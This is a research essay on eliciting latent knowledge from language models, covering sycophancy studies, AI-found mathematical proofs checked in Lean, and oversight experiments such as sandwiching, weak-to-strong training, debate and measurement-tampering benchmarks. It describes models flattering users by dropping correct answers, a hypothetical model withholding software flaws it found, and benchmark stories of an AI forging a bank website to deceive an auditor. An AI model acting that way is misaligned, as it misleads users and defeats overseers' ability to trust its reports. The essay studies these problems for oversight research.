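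The 1,000-question example also assumed that a model either knows an answer or does not. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, found that knowledge comes in degrees. They put the same facts and mathematics problems to 16 models in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, and measured how much the internal representation of each item changed. Of the items that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly in the original wording, it answered 83.8% of those with stable representations correctly under the changed conditions, but only 66.3% of those with unstable ones. More accurate models did not consistently have more stable representations. For some correct answers, there may be no single stable belief for a direct translator to translate.

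### Telling users what they already believe

The clearest sign of the difficulty at human level is sycophancy, in which a model answers correctly on its own but then repeats the user's wrong answer. Detecting it requires no probe. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of openly available models, from raw models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with further training. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely.

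The size of the effect varies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao on questions drawn from real web searches. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, a stated wrong belief turned at most 12.1% of correct answers into incorrect ones (DeepSeek). Initially uncertain answers were more fragile, and with reasoning switched on, up to 56.1% of them became incorrect (Qwen). Those cases are weaker evidence of withheld knowledge, since an unsure model had less to withhold. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) likewise treats conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty.

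Sycophancy seems to come from the same kind of error as the 16 wrong labels. If raters tend to approve of answers that agree with them, their approval contains a predictable error, and training rewards a model for learning it. The results from Yao and colleagues fit this account but do not establish it, because further training changes much else about a model, including how it takes part in a conversation.

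A sycophantic model also differs from a human simulator in that it responds to an opinion the user has stated, whereas a human simulator would work out what people think without being told. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced how a stated opinion takes effect in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user gave an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to influence the outcome around layer 12, and the answer formed only from layer 17 onwards. Switching off a few of the components that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

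The components that retrieved the answer carried the correct one when the user expressed no view, but carried the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. So the user's opinion may change which answer the model retrieves, rather than lead it to agree while hiding a true belief. Chen and colleagues also needed to know the right answers to develop the fix, because they used them to choose the questions and find the components responsible.

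### What still requires a gap

The first premise is too broad if it means that every difficulty in ELK depends on a knowledge gap. Predictable errors in the labels favour the wrong reporter even on questions people can check. Telling a model's own belief apart from Alice's is hard even when the experimenters know the answer, and so is getting a probe trained on one kind of statement to work on another. Researchers can study all of these problems on current models, and if a method fails on them, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions.

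An undetectable failure requires a knowledge gap. Farquhar and colleagues discovered that their probes had learned to distinguish "banana" from "shed" because they could compare the probes' answers with the actual sentiment of the reviews. They could not have discovered this from the loss, since a probe that separates bananas from sheds can score as well as one that separates truth from falsehood. If nobody could have answered the questions, they would have had a confident, consistent probe and no reason to doubt it.

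## What current models know that people do not

The second premise of the objection is that current language models rarely know anything their overseers could not check. Burns defended a version of it in December 2022, writing that GPT-3 was at most human-level. In the same month, other researchers reported that GPT-3 was far better than people at predicting the next token, the task it was trained to do.

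### Guessing the next word

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a game in which people tried the same task. Each player worked through a passage from the web, guessing each token and then seeing the right one. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same material, and a model more than a thousand times smaller also beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took them about five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

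Some of the difference may arise because tokens are an unnatural unit for people. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but that filter also removed many rare names, which models may be better at because they have read more. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also warns that models might be ahead because of how much general knowledge they store. That caveat matters for showing that models plan better than people, but it matters less for ELK, since stored facts are knowledge too.

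In a second game, the researchers estimated how much probability people gave to the token that came next. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the players compared two at a time. Suppose there were only three possible tokens and a player thought the true one twice as likely as each of the others. The tokens then have relative weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the player gave the true token a probability of 1/2. The researchers did a similar calculation with a sample of likely tokens. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate assumes that all players had the same probabilities in mind and that they played optimally, and the researchers called the second assumption questionable.

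The players could not see the rest of the passage, which contained the right token, so these answers are at level 3 of the scale (checkable only from records the overseer lacks). But they are a poor counterexample to Burns, because the text supplies the right answer for every guess and developers never need a person to judge one. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledged that language models still had a reputation for being worse than people at answering questions and writing code.

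### Reading traits from a blog or an eye

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses guessing an author's gender as a task on which language models are far better than people. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which the man had written. They were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. A language model reached 80%. The researchers checked the answers against the genders the bloggers had stated.

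The annotators' labels were too poor to bring out this ability. On the 48 pairs meant for teaching the model the task, they were only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with those labels got less out of it than it could do. Wen and colleagues instead had the model label the pairs itself. Their method starts with a few random labels, then goes through the pairs one at a time, giving each the label the model finds likeliest in view of all the others. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score on

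αP − I

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, I counts contradictions (such as labeling both posts in a pair as the man's), and α sets the balance between them. The method keeps a new label if it raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, to prevent the search from getting stuck. The method did as well as training on the correct labels.

Nobody planted this knowledge, and the people asked for it could not supply it, so this is a natural knowledge gap, though a small one. A better overseer would probably shrink it. The five annotators were not well equipped, and a linguist with thousands of blogs by known authors could fit a statistical model that might do as well. The bloggers' profiles put the answers at level 3 in any case. The method also has a limit that matters for stranger kinds of knowledge. When the researchers invented a preference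 for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at finding that preference, because the model's concept of a good poem did not involve the sun.

An earlier and more striking example comes from medicine, though it involved a network that was not a language model. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained the network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients and found that it could tell a patient's sex. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not thought that such photographs contained this information, so they could not have labelled the training examples by looking. The labels came from the patients' records, which again makes this level 3, but the records contained nothing about which features of a photograph indicate sex.

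### Facts that a model almost never states

Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can rank the right answer first when the model never produces it. This might look like a stronger example, since the knowledge doesn't appear in the model's output. They also made a stricter count, which included a question only if none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe still ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. This happened on 7.2% of the questions.

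How much of a model's knowledge stays hidden depends on how one asks. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method that used only the model's outputs, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's figure is low because asking it whether a proposed answer was correct worked nearly as well as the probe. Some of this knowledge is therefore hidden only when one asks the model to produce the answer itself.

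The answers came from a public database, so they are not hidden from people in general and are at level 2 at most. Although these models express less than they know, they do not know more than people do.

### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, a good test of research mathematics still used problems that people had solved. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model on ten problems set by leading specialists, at least two of which had been open for years before the specialists solved them. OpenAI acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, but in this case the experts already knew the answers.

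By August the companies were announcing results that nobody had known. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. OpenAI's model produced the arguments, and its staff helped formalise them in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but had found a lesser result while trying. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, and two of the company's mathematicians examined the work.

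On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. Human mathematicians were already closing in on one. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

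On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that they came from an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

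About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Within two days, three papers had been withdrawn because experts had found a significant error, and others needed corrections because errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to have serious errors. He was most worried about the majority that had not been checked in Lean.

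A withdrawn paper shows that the model was wrong, but not whether it knew about the error, and ELK applies only if it did. Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Those failures would help settle how far to trust the model's judgement that it has a proof.

Some proofs are useful before anyone has checked them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had helped him avoid some technical difficulties. Nobody had yet checked the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. An expert with enough time may be able to check such a proof (level 2). If not, someone can try to translate it into Lean (level 4, checkable only later or by machine). Until someone checks the proof in either way, a mathematician who relies on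 it is trusting the model.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true. Suppose the disproof is right and a model had worked it out before anyone asked. A direct translator would have said that the hypothesis is false, while a human simulator would have agreed with the experts that it is probably true. Experts labelling the answers would have preferred the simulator's. Showing them the disproof could change their minds, but only if the model produced it.

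### The Riemann hypothesis

In the largest case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

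A day later, volunteers had checked the proof, and they announced full confidence in it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the file.

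The proof's length is a weaker sign of its difficulty than it first seemed. Alpöge initially put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. One person reading 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish, but a team of 20 reading at the same pace could divide it up and finish in about five months. By 25 November, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to write shorter versions. *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the more compact one had about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and found no errors.

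People have made less progress in understanding the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page account of its ideas with the help of several AI systems, but the account still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results. Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People lacked a proof here more than an answer. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* points out that mathematicians had built a large body of work on the assumption that Riemann was right. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Several people soon used AI to find possible problems in it, so in that case models made it easier to check a person's claim.

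### What a proof checker leaves to people

A mathematician who accepts the Riemann proof only because Lean verified it has not followed the argument. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that have passed Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know them until he has studied them.

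That is a fair description, but the authority is Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, rather than the model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. What matters for ELK is whether overseers have to trust the model's claim. With a Lean proof they do not, even if none of them could explain why the theorem is true.

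People still have to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of physicists later released Lean code for the proof. Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly rules out. His complaint does not depend on any error in the code. He reached his conclusion by comparing the theorem stated in the code with the official problem, which takes expertise but no insight into the proof.

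Lean also checks only what is in the code. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI thought its models might have found two different proofs. A reader who trusted the paper because the code had passed would have been trusting a proof that nobody had verified.

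This is a mild example of a serious problem. Suppose developers ask a model to explain its proof and reward explanations that mathematicians find convincing. The theorem would still be correct, because Lean has checked it, but the training would favour explanations that sound right to mathematicians, whether or not they are accurate. In the Navier–Stokes case, people were able to find the mismatch within a month because they could compare the mathematics in the paper and the code line by line. Many explanations have no such counterpart to be checked against.

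### Software flaws and forecasts

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which Finke and colleagues mention, is a similar ability. Most programmers could not find the flaws the model finds, but once it reports one, an engineer can test for it, so the answer is at level 2.

Suppose instead that the model searches a company's software and reports no flaws. It may have found none, or it may have found one and left it out. The company can hire specialists or run other models over the same code, but if they also report no flaws, it still can't tell whether there were none to find or one was left out. This is the closest current models come to the SmartVault, though the danger is still hypothetical because the example supposes that the model withholds what it found.

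Forecasts are at level 4, but people cannot check a probability by waiting for the result. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and she loses, 70% may still have been the best estimate. With about a hundred forecasts, people could begin to tell whether events the model rates at 70% happen 70% or 80% of the time, but not whether it reported what it believed about any one election. Christiano and colleagues might not have counted a misreported probability as a failure, since they required the answer to be plainly wrong, and an estimate of 70% for a single event rarely is.

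### Checking an answer once somebody has stated it

A defender of the second premise can accept all of this and reply that people could check almost every answer once they had it. They could read on to find the next word, consult the blogger's profile or the patient's file, test the program, or run the proof through Lean. None of these answers is at level 5, where no known check exists. The premise therefore nearly holds if the people checking are a well-equipped team.

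This is the defender's best reply, and it is correct about the documented cases, but it is weaker as evidence about models in general. Researchers could report that a model beat people at guessing bloggers' gender only because the bloggers had stated it. Without those statements, the model might have been just as accurate, but nobody could have shown it. The published record would look much as it does now even if models had a good deal of level 5 knowledge, so the lack of examples is little reassurance that they don't.

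The reply also depends on the model stating its answer. People can verify a software flaw that a model reports, but being able to verify it does not make the model report it. Overseers who do not know there is something to find will give the same rating to a model that found nothing and a model that did not report what it found.

The effort of checking is a further problem, because a team that can check any one answer cannot necessarily check enough answers to train a model on. Dozens of people spent time verifying the Riemann proof, with tools that mathematicians had taken years to build. Training a model requires a great many judgements, on subjects that mostly have no equivalent of Lean.

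The best candidates for level 5 are answers about how a model succeeds. A patient's file records the patient's sex, but not which features of the photograph a network uses to identify it. The next page of a text shows that GPT-3 guessed the right word, but not which regularities it used. Even these examples are uncertain, because if a model works like Vafa and colleagues' orbit model, there may be no interesting explanation of its success. The ideas behind the Riemann proof also looked out of reach in November, but within days Rubinstein had a partial account of them. Answers that appear to be level 5 may often be level 2 answers that nobody has yet spent the time on.

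### How much of the premise is left

In 2022 it was nearly true that language models knew nothing humans could not check. The clear exception was next-token prediction, which needed no human labels. An informed person could judge the answers to most questions people would ask a language model in words, so Burns was right about GPT-3 for the purposes of training it.

As of December 2026, no single overseer, however expert, can check everything that models know. Claude helped find a proof that its supervisor had not mastered and no mathematician fully understood, and OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results faster than specialists could referee them. But people have not yet identified an answer that a model knows and that could not be checked using records, machines or a well-equipped team. Defenders of the objection have therefore had to stop claiming that models know too little and argue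 instead that people can still check what models know by these other means.

That change weakens the objection. An experimenter needs an overseer who cannot check the answers and a separate source of ground truth, and levels 3 and 4 provide both. For example, researchers could ask mathematicians to judge some of OpenAI's manuscripts without seeing the Lean proofs, train a reporter on their verdicts, and use Lean to grade the reporter. The model would already have the knowledge, so the researchers would only have to arrange the overseers' ignorance. One practical obstacle is a shortage of confirmed errors. A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but a failed attempt to write one doesn't show that the result is wrong. The researchers would therefore have plenty of confirmed theorems but would need many more confirmed errors than the few that experts have found so far.

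## Gaps made by withholding information or ability from the overseer

Since at least 2022, researchers have created gaps between models and their overseers by limiting the overseer and leaving the model unchanged. Some choose an overseer who can't answer the questions, and others let the model read a document that they hide from the overseer. In both cases, the researchers keep the correct answers for grading. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, but researchers still build on their designs.

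### Supervisors who know less than the model

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the original ELK report, proposed testing oversight on models that were already better than ordinary people at some task but worse than specialists. The design became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They explained the design with Cotra's example of medical advice from GPT-3, which was trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on debunked studies and uninformed social media posts.

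The non-experts have to get good medical advice out of such a model without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They can prompt or train the model, and might, for instance, accept only answers that stay consistent when they vary the question. They continue until they are convinced that the advice is reliable, and doctors grade it only after that. If the advice is bad, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can trust at the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a model that outperforms all experts.

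Bowman and colleagues simplified this by letting participants chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not train it, and by using an answer key instead of experts. One group of five people answered exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another five answered questions about short stories that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but they had only five minutes. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

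| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants worked out their own ways of questioning the model. On the exams, some asked whether each answer choice was true or false and cleared the conversation between questions, which exposed contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations and then looked for them in the text. They still trusted the model too much. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Sometimes they accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to question it.

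This was only a rough imitation of ELK. When the researchers asked the model the exam questions directly, it scored 57.2%, the same as the unaided participants. The team may therefore have succeeded as much by pooling what the people and the model each knew as by drawing out knowledge that the people lacked. The gap on the stories came from a time limit, and half an hour of reading would have closed it. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked, although their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the work and the second.

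The researchers also excluded one person from each group for doing too well. Without help, those two scored 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories, better than the model. Excluding them was reasonable because they had no gap to study, but it makes the model's help look more generally useful than it was.

### Small models that train large ones

In December 2022 Collin Burns wrote that there were too few good ways to evaluate research on superhuman knowledge. A year later, at OpenAI, he helped design one that needs no human overseers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small language model to stand in for the overseer and a larger one to stand in for the model that knows more. The experiment has three steps.

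1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task. Its accuracy on new questions is the weak score.
2. Let the small model label more questions, and train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model's accuracy is the result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best it can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

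(result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The large model has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. If it had copied every answer its supervisor would give, including the errors, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap. A human simulator would behave this way, with the small model in the human's place. Even at 0.6, the large model misses 8 more questions in every 100 than it would have with correct labels, and an overseer without the answer key could not tell which ones.

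The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. They began with 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student far larger, the student recovered more than 20% of the gap. The largest students often recovered more than half.

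The researchers added a term to the training that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training with this term did slightly worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in size.

The second task was to find the best first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while students only a little larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, which is a bad sign for people who hope to supervise models far more capable than they are. Results improved when the small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for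 the next. In early tests, this method barely helped on the language tasks.

The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to how companies train assistants. A reward model learns to predict which of several replies people will prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well with it. Students did worst on this task, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct answers" were people's stated preferences, so even the ceiling measured how well a model predicts human judgement, and the experiment did not test knowledge beyond the human level.

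Burns and colleagues also checked how much the students imitated their supervisors. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student will agree with it on exactly that 60%. Any higher agreement means that the student is copying mistakes. The researchers had trained the students to match their supervisors' labels, and the students did copy some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. This is encouraging, but the researchers caution that human errors may be much easier for future models to copy than a smaller network's errors are for today's models.

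When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. An overseer who really knew less than the student would only see it agreeing with her more and more, and might well mistake that for progress.

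Another result looks very much like latent knowledge. On some of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct answers on the original large model's activations was right 72% of the time. After the large model was trained on the faulty labels, a new probe of the same kind was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the model's own answers. Training on partly wrong labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, though the model's answers did not fully reflect it and the probe still needed correct labels to find it.

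*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to training too long on its labels. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves under certain assumptions that the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Disagreement is therefore necessary for improvement, but an overseer can treat it as a sign of improvement only if she knows that the assumptions hold. They seem least likely to hold where something has systematically fooled her.

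### Debates over a text the judge cannot read

Hiding information gives experimenters finer control than choosing a less able overseer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Two debaters who had the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges received a small penalty for each extra round, so nobody could win by gradually quoting the whole story. On average, the debaters revealed 3.5% of it.

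The debaters and judges were people, many from New York University's debating team, with the debaters standing in for more capable future models. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate gave no advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted less of the story and was poor at arguing for falsehoods.

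A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judges, who were either people or models, had not seen the story.

| Judge's accuracy | Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Model experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | Model experts, model judges (Khan and colleagues) |
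|---|---|---|---|
| Without an expert | about 50% (guessing) | 60% | 48% |
| One expert, wrong half the time | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing experts | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | about 92.5% (estimate) | at least 89% (earlier study) | 92.5% |

The setup with one expert is closest to ELK, because an overseer who questions a reporter has no second expert to contradict it. Judges in this setup also do worse as the expert becomes more skilled. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, since in debate the added skill helped the side with the right answer more.

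A more recent study of single assistants, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reports that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the people they talked to were unsure. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but participants began with at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. In one of the experiments, arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

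The debates depended heavily on quotations. A judge who cannot read the story can still trust a genuine quotation, and so can check part of the evidence quickly. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The SmartVault's owner has no such check, because her only source is the camera feed, and a thief may have tampered with it. A model's knowledge may also come from its training as a whole, leaving no passage to quote.

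In Friedl and colleagues' terms this is only an observation gap, because the judges were otherwise as capable as the debaters. Each debater defends the answer it is given and need not report what it believes, so debate can help an overseer reach the truth without producing an honest reporter.

### Asking whether the diamond is there or only seems to be

Measurement tampering is the design closest to the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several sensors report whether an event happened. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the researchers then try to turn it into a classifier that distinguishes events that really happened from those the sensors falsely report.

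One of the four sets is a SmartVault written in Python. Each example is a short program that puts a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then take turns acting. Afterwards, three sensors report the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the protector rewrites the code behind the shine and print sensors so that they always give the expected readings. The robber then swaps the diamond for a rock of the same hardness, so all three sensors still indicate a diamond after it is gone.

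The training examples come in two groups.

- **Trusted examples** use only simple actions that cannot fool all the sensors, so their readings can serve as correct labels. There are 5,000 of them.
- **Untrusted examples** also use more complicated actions. There are 20,000, and in a tenth of them every sensor reports a diamond that has gone. The methods see the sensor readings but never the truth.

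As in the SmartVault, a classifier that detects the diamond and one that predicts whether all the sensors will report it give the same answers on the trusted examples. On the untrusted examples, the second classifier is wrong wherever somebody has fooled the sensors, and it always errs by reporting a missing diamond as present. The weak-to-strong experiments lack this one-sided error, because a small model's mistakes go in both directions and come from its limited ability rather than from something that hides the truth.

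The researchers graded each method by taking one example in which the diamond was there and one in which the sensors falsely indicated that it was, and checking which received the higher score. Random guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. The most obvious method is to train on the trusted examples and hope that the training carries over to the others. A more sophisticated method finds programs in which the sensors disagree, since something must have interfered with at least one of them, and trains a probe to recognise those programs from the model's activations, in the hope that the same internal signal appears when the interference succeeds completely.

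On the diamond set, four methods beat the simple ones. The researchers are inconsistent about whether these four come close to a probe trained on the truth. In one place they write that none does, and in another that all four do. A second set contains stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and may instead deceive its auditor, for example by forging the bank's website. On this set, the probe for disagreeing sensors did best but was far from perfect, and some simple methods did worse than guessing. That probe also helped on a third, very artificial set about the properties of texts.

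No method beat the simplest ones on the fourth set, which is the closest to ordinary work. The task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. One faulty program should add two numbers but doubles the first, so it passes its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The methods' failure is hard to interpret, because the models were poor at predicting the test results and did badly even after training on the correct answers. The models may have lacked the knowledge that the methods were meant to find.

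The task is easier than ELK in some ways. A thief who fools only some of the sensors leaves inconsistent readings, and the most successful probe learned from those inconsistencies. Roger and colleagues argue that such traces might make tampering easier to detect than other hidden facts are to elicit. They also wrote the tampering themselves, so no AI had searched for a way past the detector. In ELK, the SmartVault's AI searches for a plan that looks good, and it could find one of the few that leave no trace. The gap is also artificial because any competent programmer could read one of these programs and see that the diamond was gone.

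### Describing a better overseer than the real one

In August 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposed a method that uses differences in the quality of oversight. Developers add a description of the overseer, including the overseer's reliability, to every training example. After training, they describe to the model an overseer better than any it has had. In the SmartVault, for example, they might train the reporter on labels from people described as having one camera or ten, then ask it to answer for somebody who can see everything.

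The experiment most relevant to ELK tested sycophancy on one-digit sums. A user gave an answer to a sum such as 3 + 4, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to call it correct or incorrect. Half the users' answers were wrong. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave s as the overseer's "suggestibility", a percentage that ranged from 33% to 100% during training and that the researchers set to 0% for the test.

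The trained model was right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with the descriptions randomly shuffled. A model that always agreed with the user would score 50%. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random starting points. Developers who have the answers can discard the three failed runs, but an overseer with a real knowledge gap would have no direct way to recognise them.

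The scoring rule also makes the test easier than it sounds. In about half the training examples, s was below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer scored higher than accepting it. The model had therefore learned from many overseers who favoured the truth. More seriously, an overseer who could not add could not apply the rule, because giving 1 point for catching an error and 0.5 for missing it requires knowing the correct sum. The experiment shows that a model can use a description of its overseer, but there was no knowledge gap in the training.

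A second experiment had no right answers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts with four different slants, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for an unbiased text. The model treated opposing sides evenly in 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% without the labels. Before any of this training, it did so in 82.0%, so the method only partly reversed the effect of the slanted texts.

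The paper acknowledges that a model may not accept the description of an imaginary overseer. This is the main uncertainty for ELK. A human simulator told that its overseer is all-seeing might answer truthfully, since such an overseer would believe the truth. Or it might keep giving the answers that satisfied its real overseers, since no all-seeing overseer has ever graded it.

### What the experimenters control

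All these designs let the experimenters decide what the overseer lacks, and each leaves out a different part of the problem.

| Design | What the experimenters control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Who supervises and what help they may use | Questions that no expert can answer |
| Weak-to-strong training | The size of the gap, through the choice of the two models | Human overseers and the mistakes they make |
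| Hidden-passage debate | Exactly which evidence the judge sees | Differences in skill, and knowledge that nobody can quote |
| Measurement tampering | When and how the sensors are wrong | An AI that searches for tampering nobody can detect |
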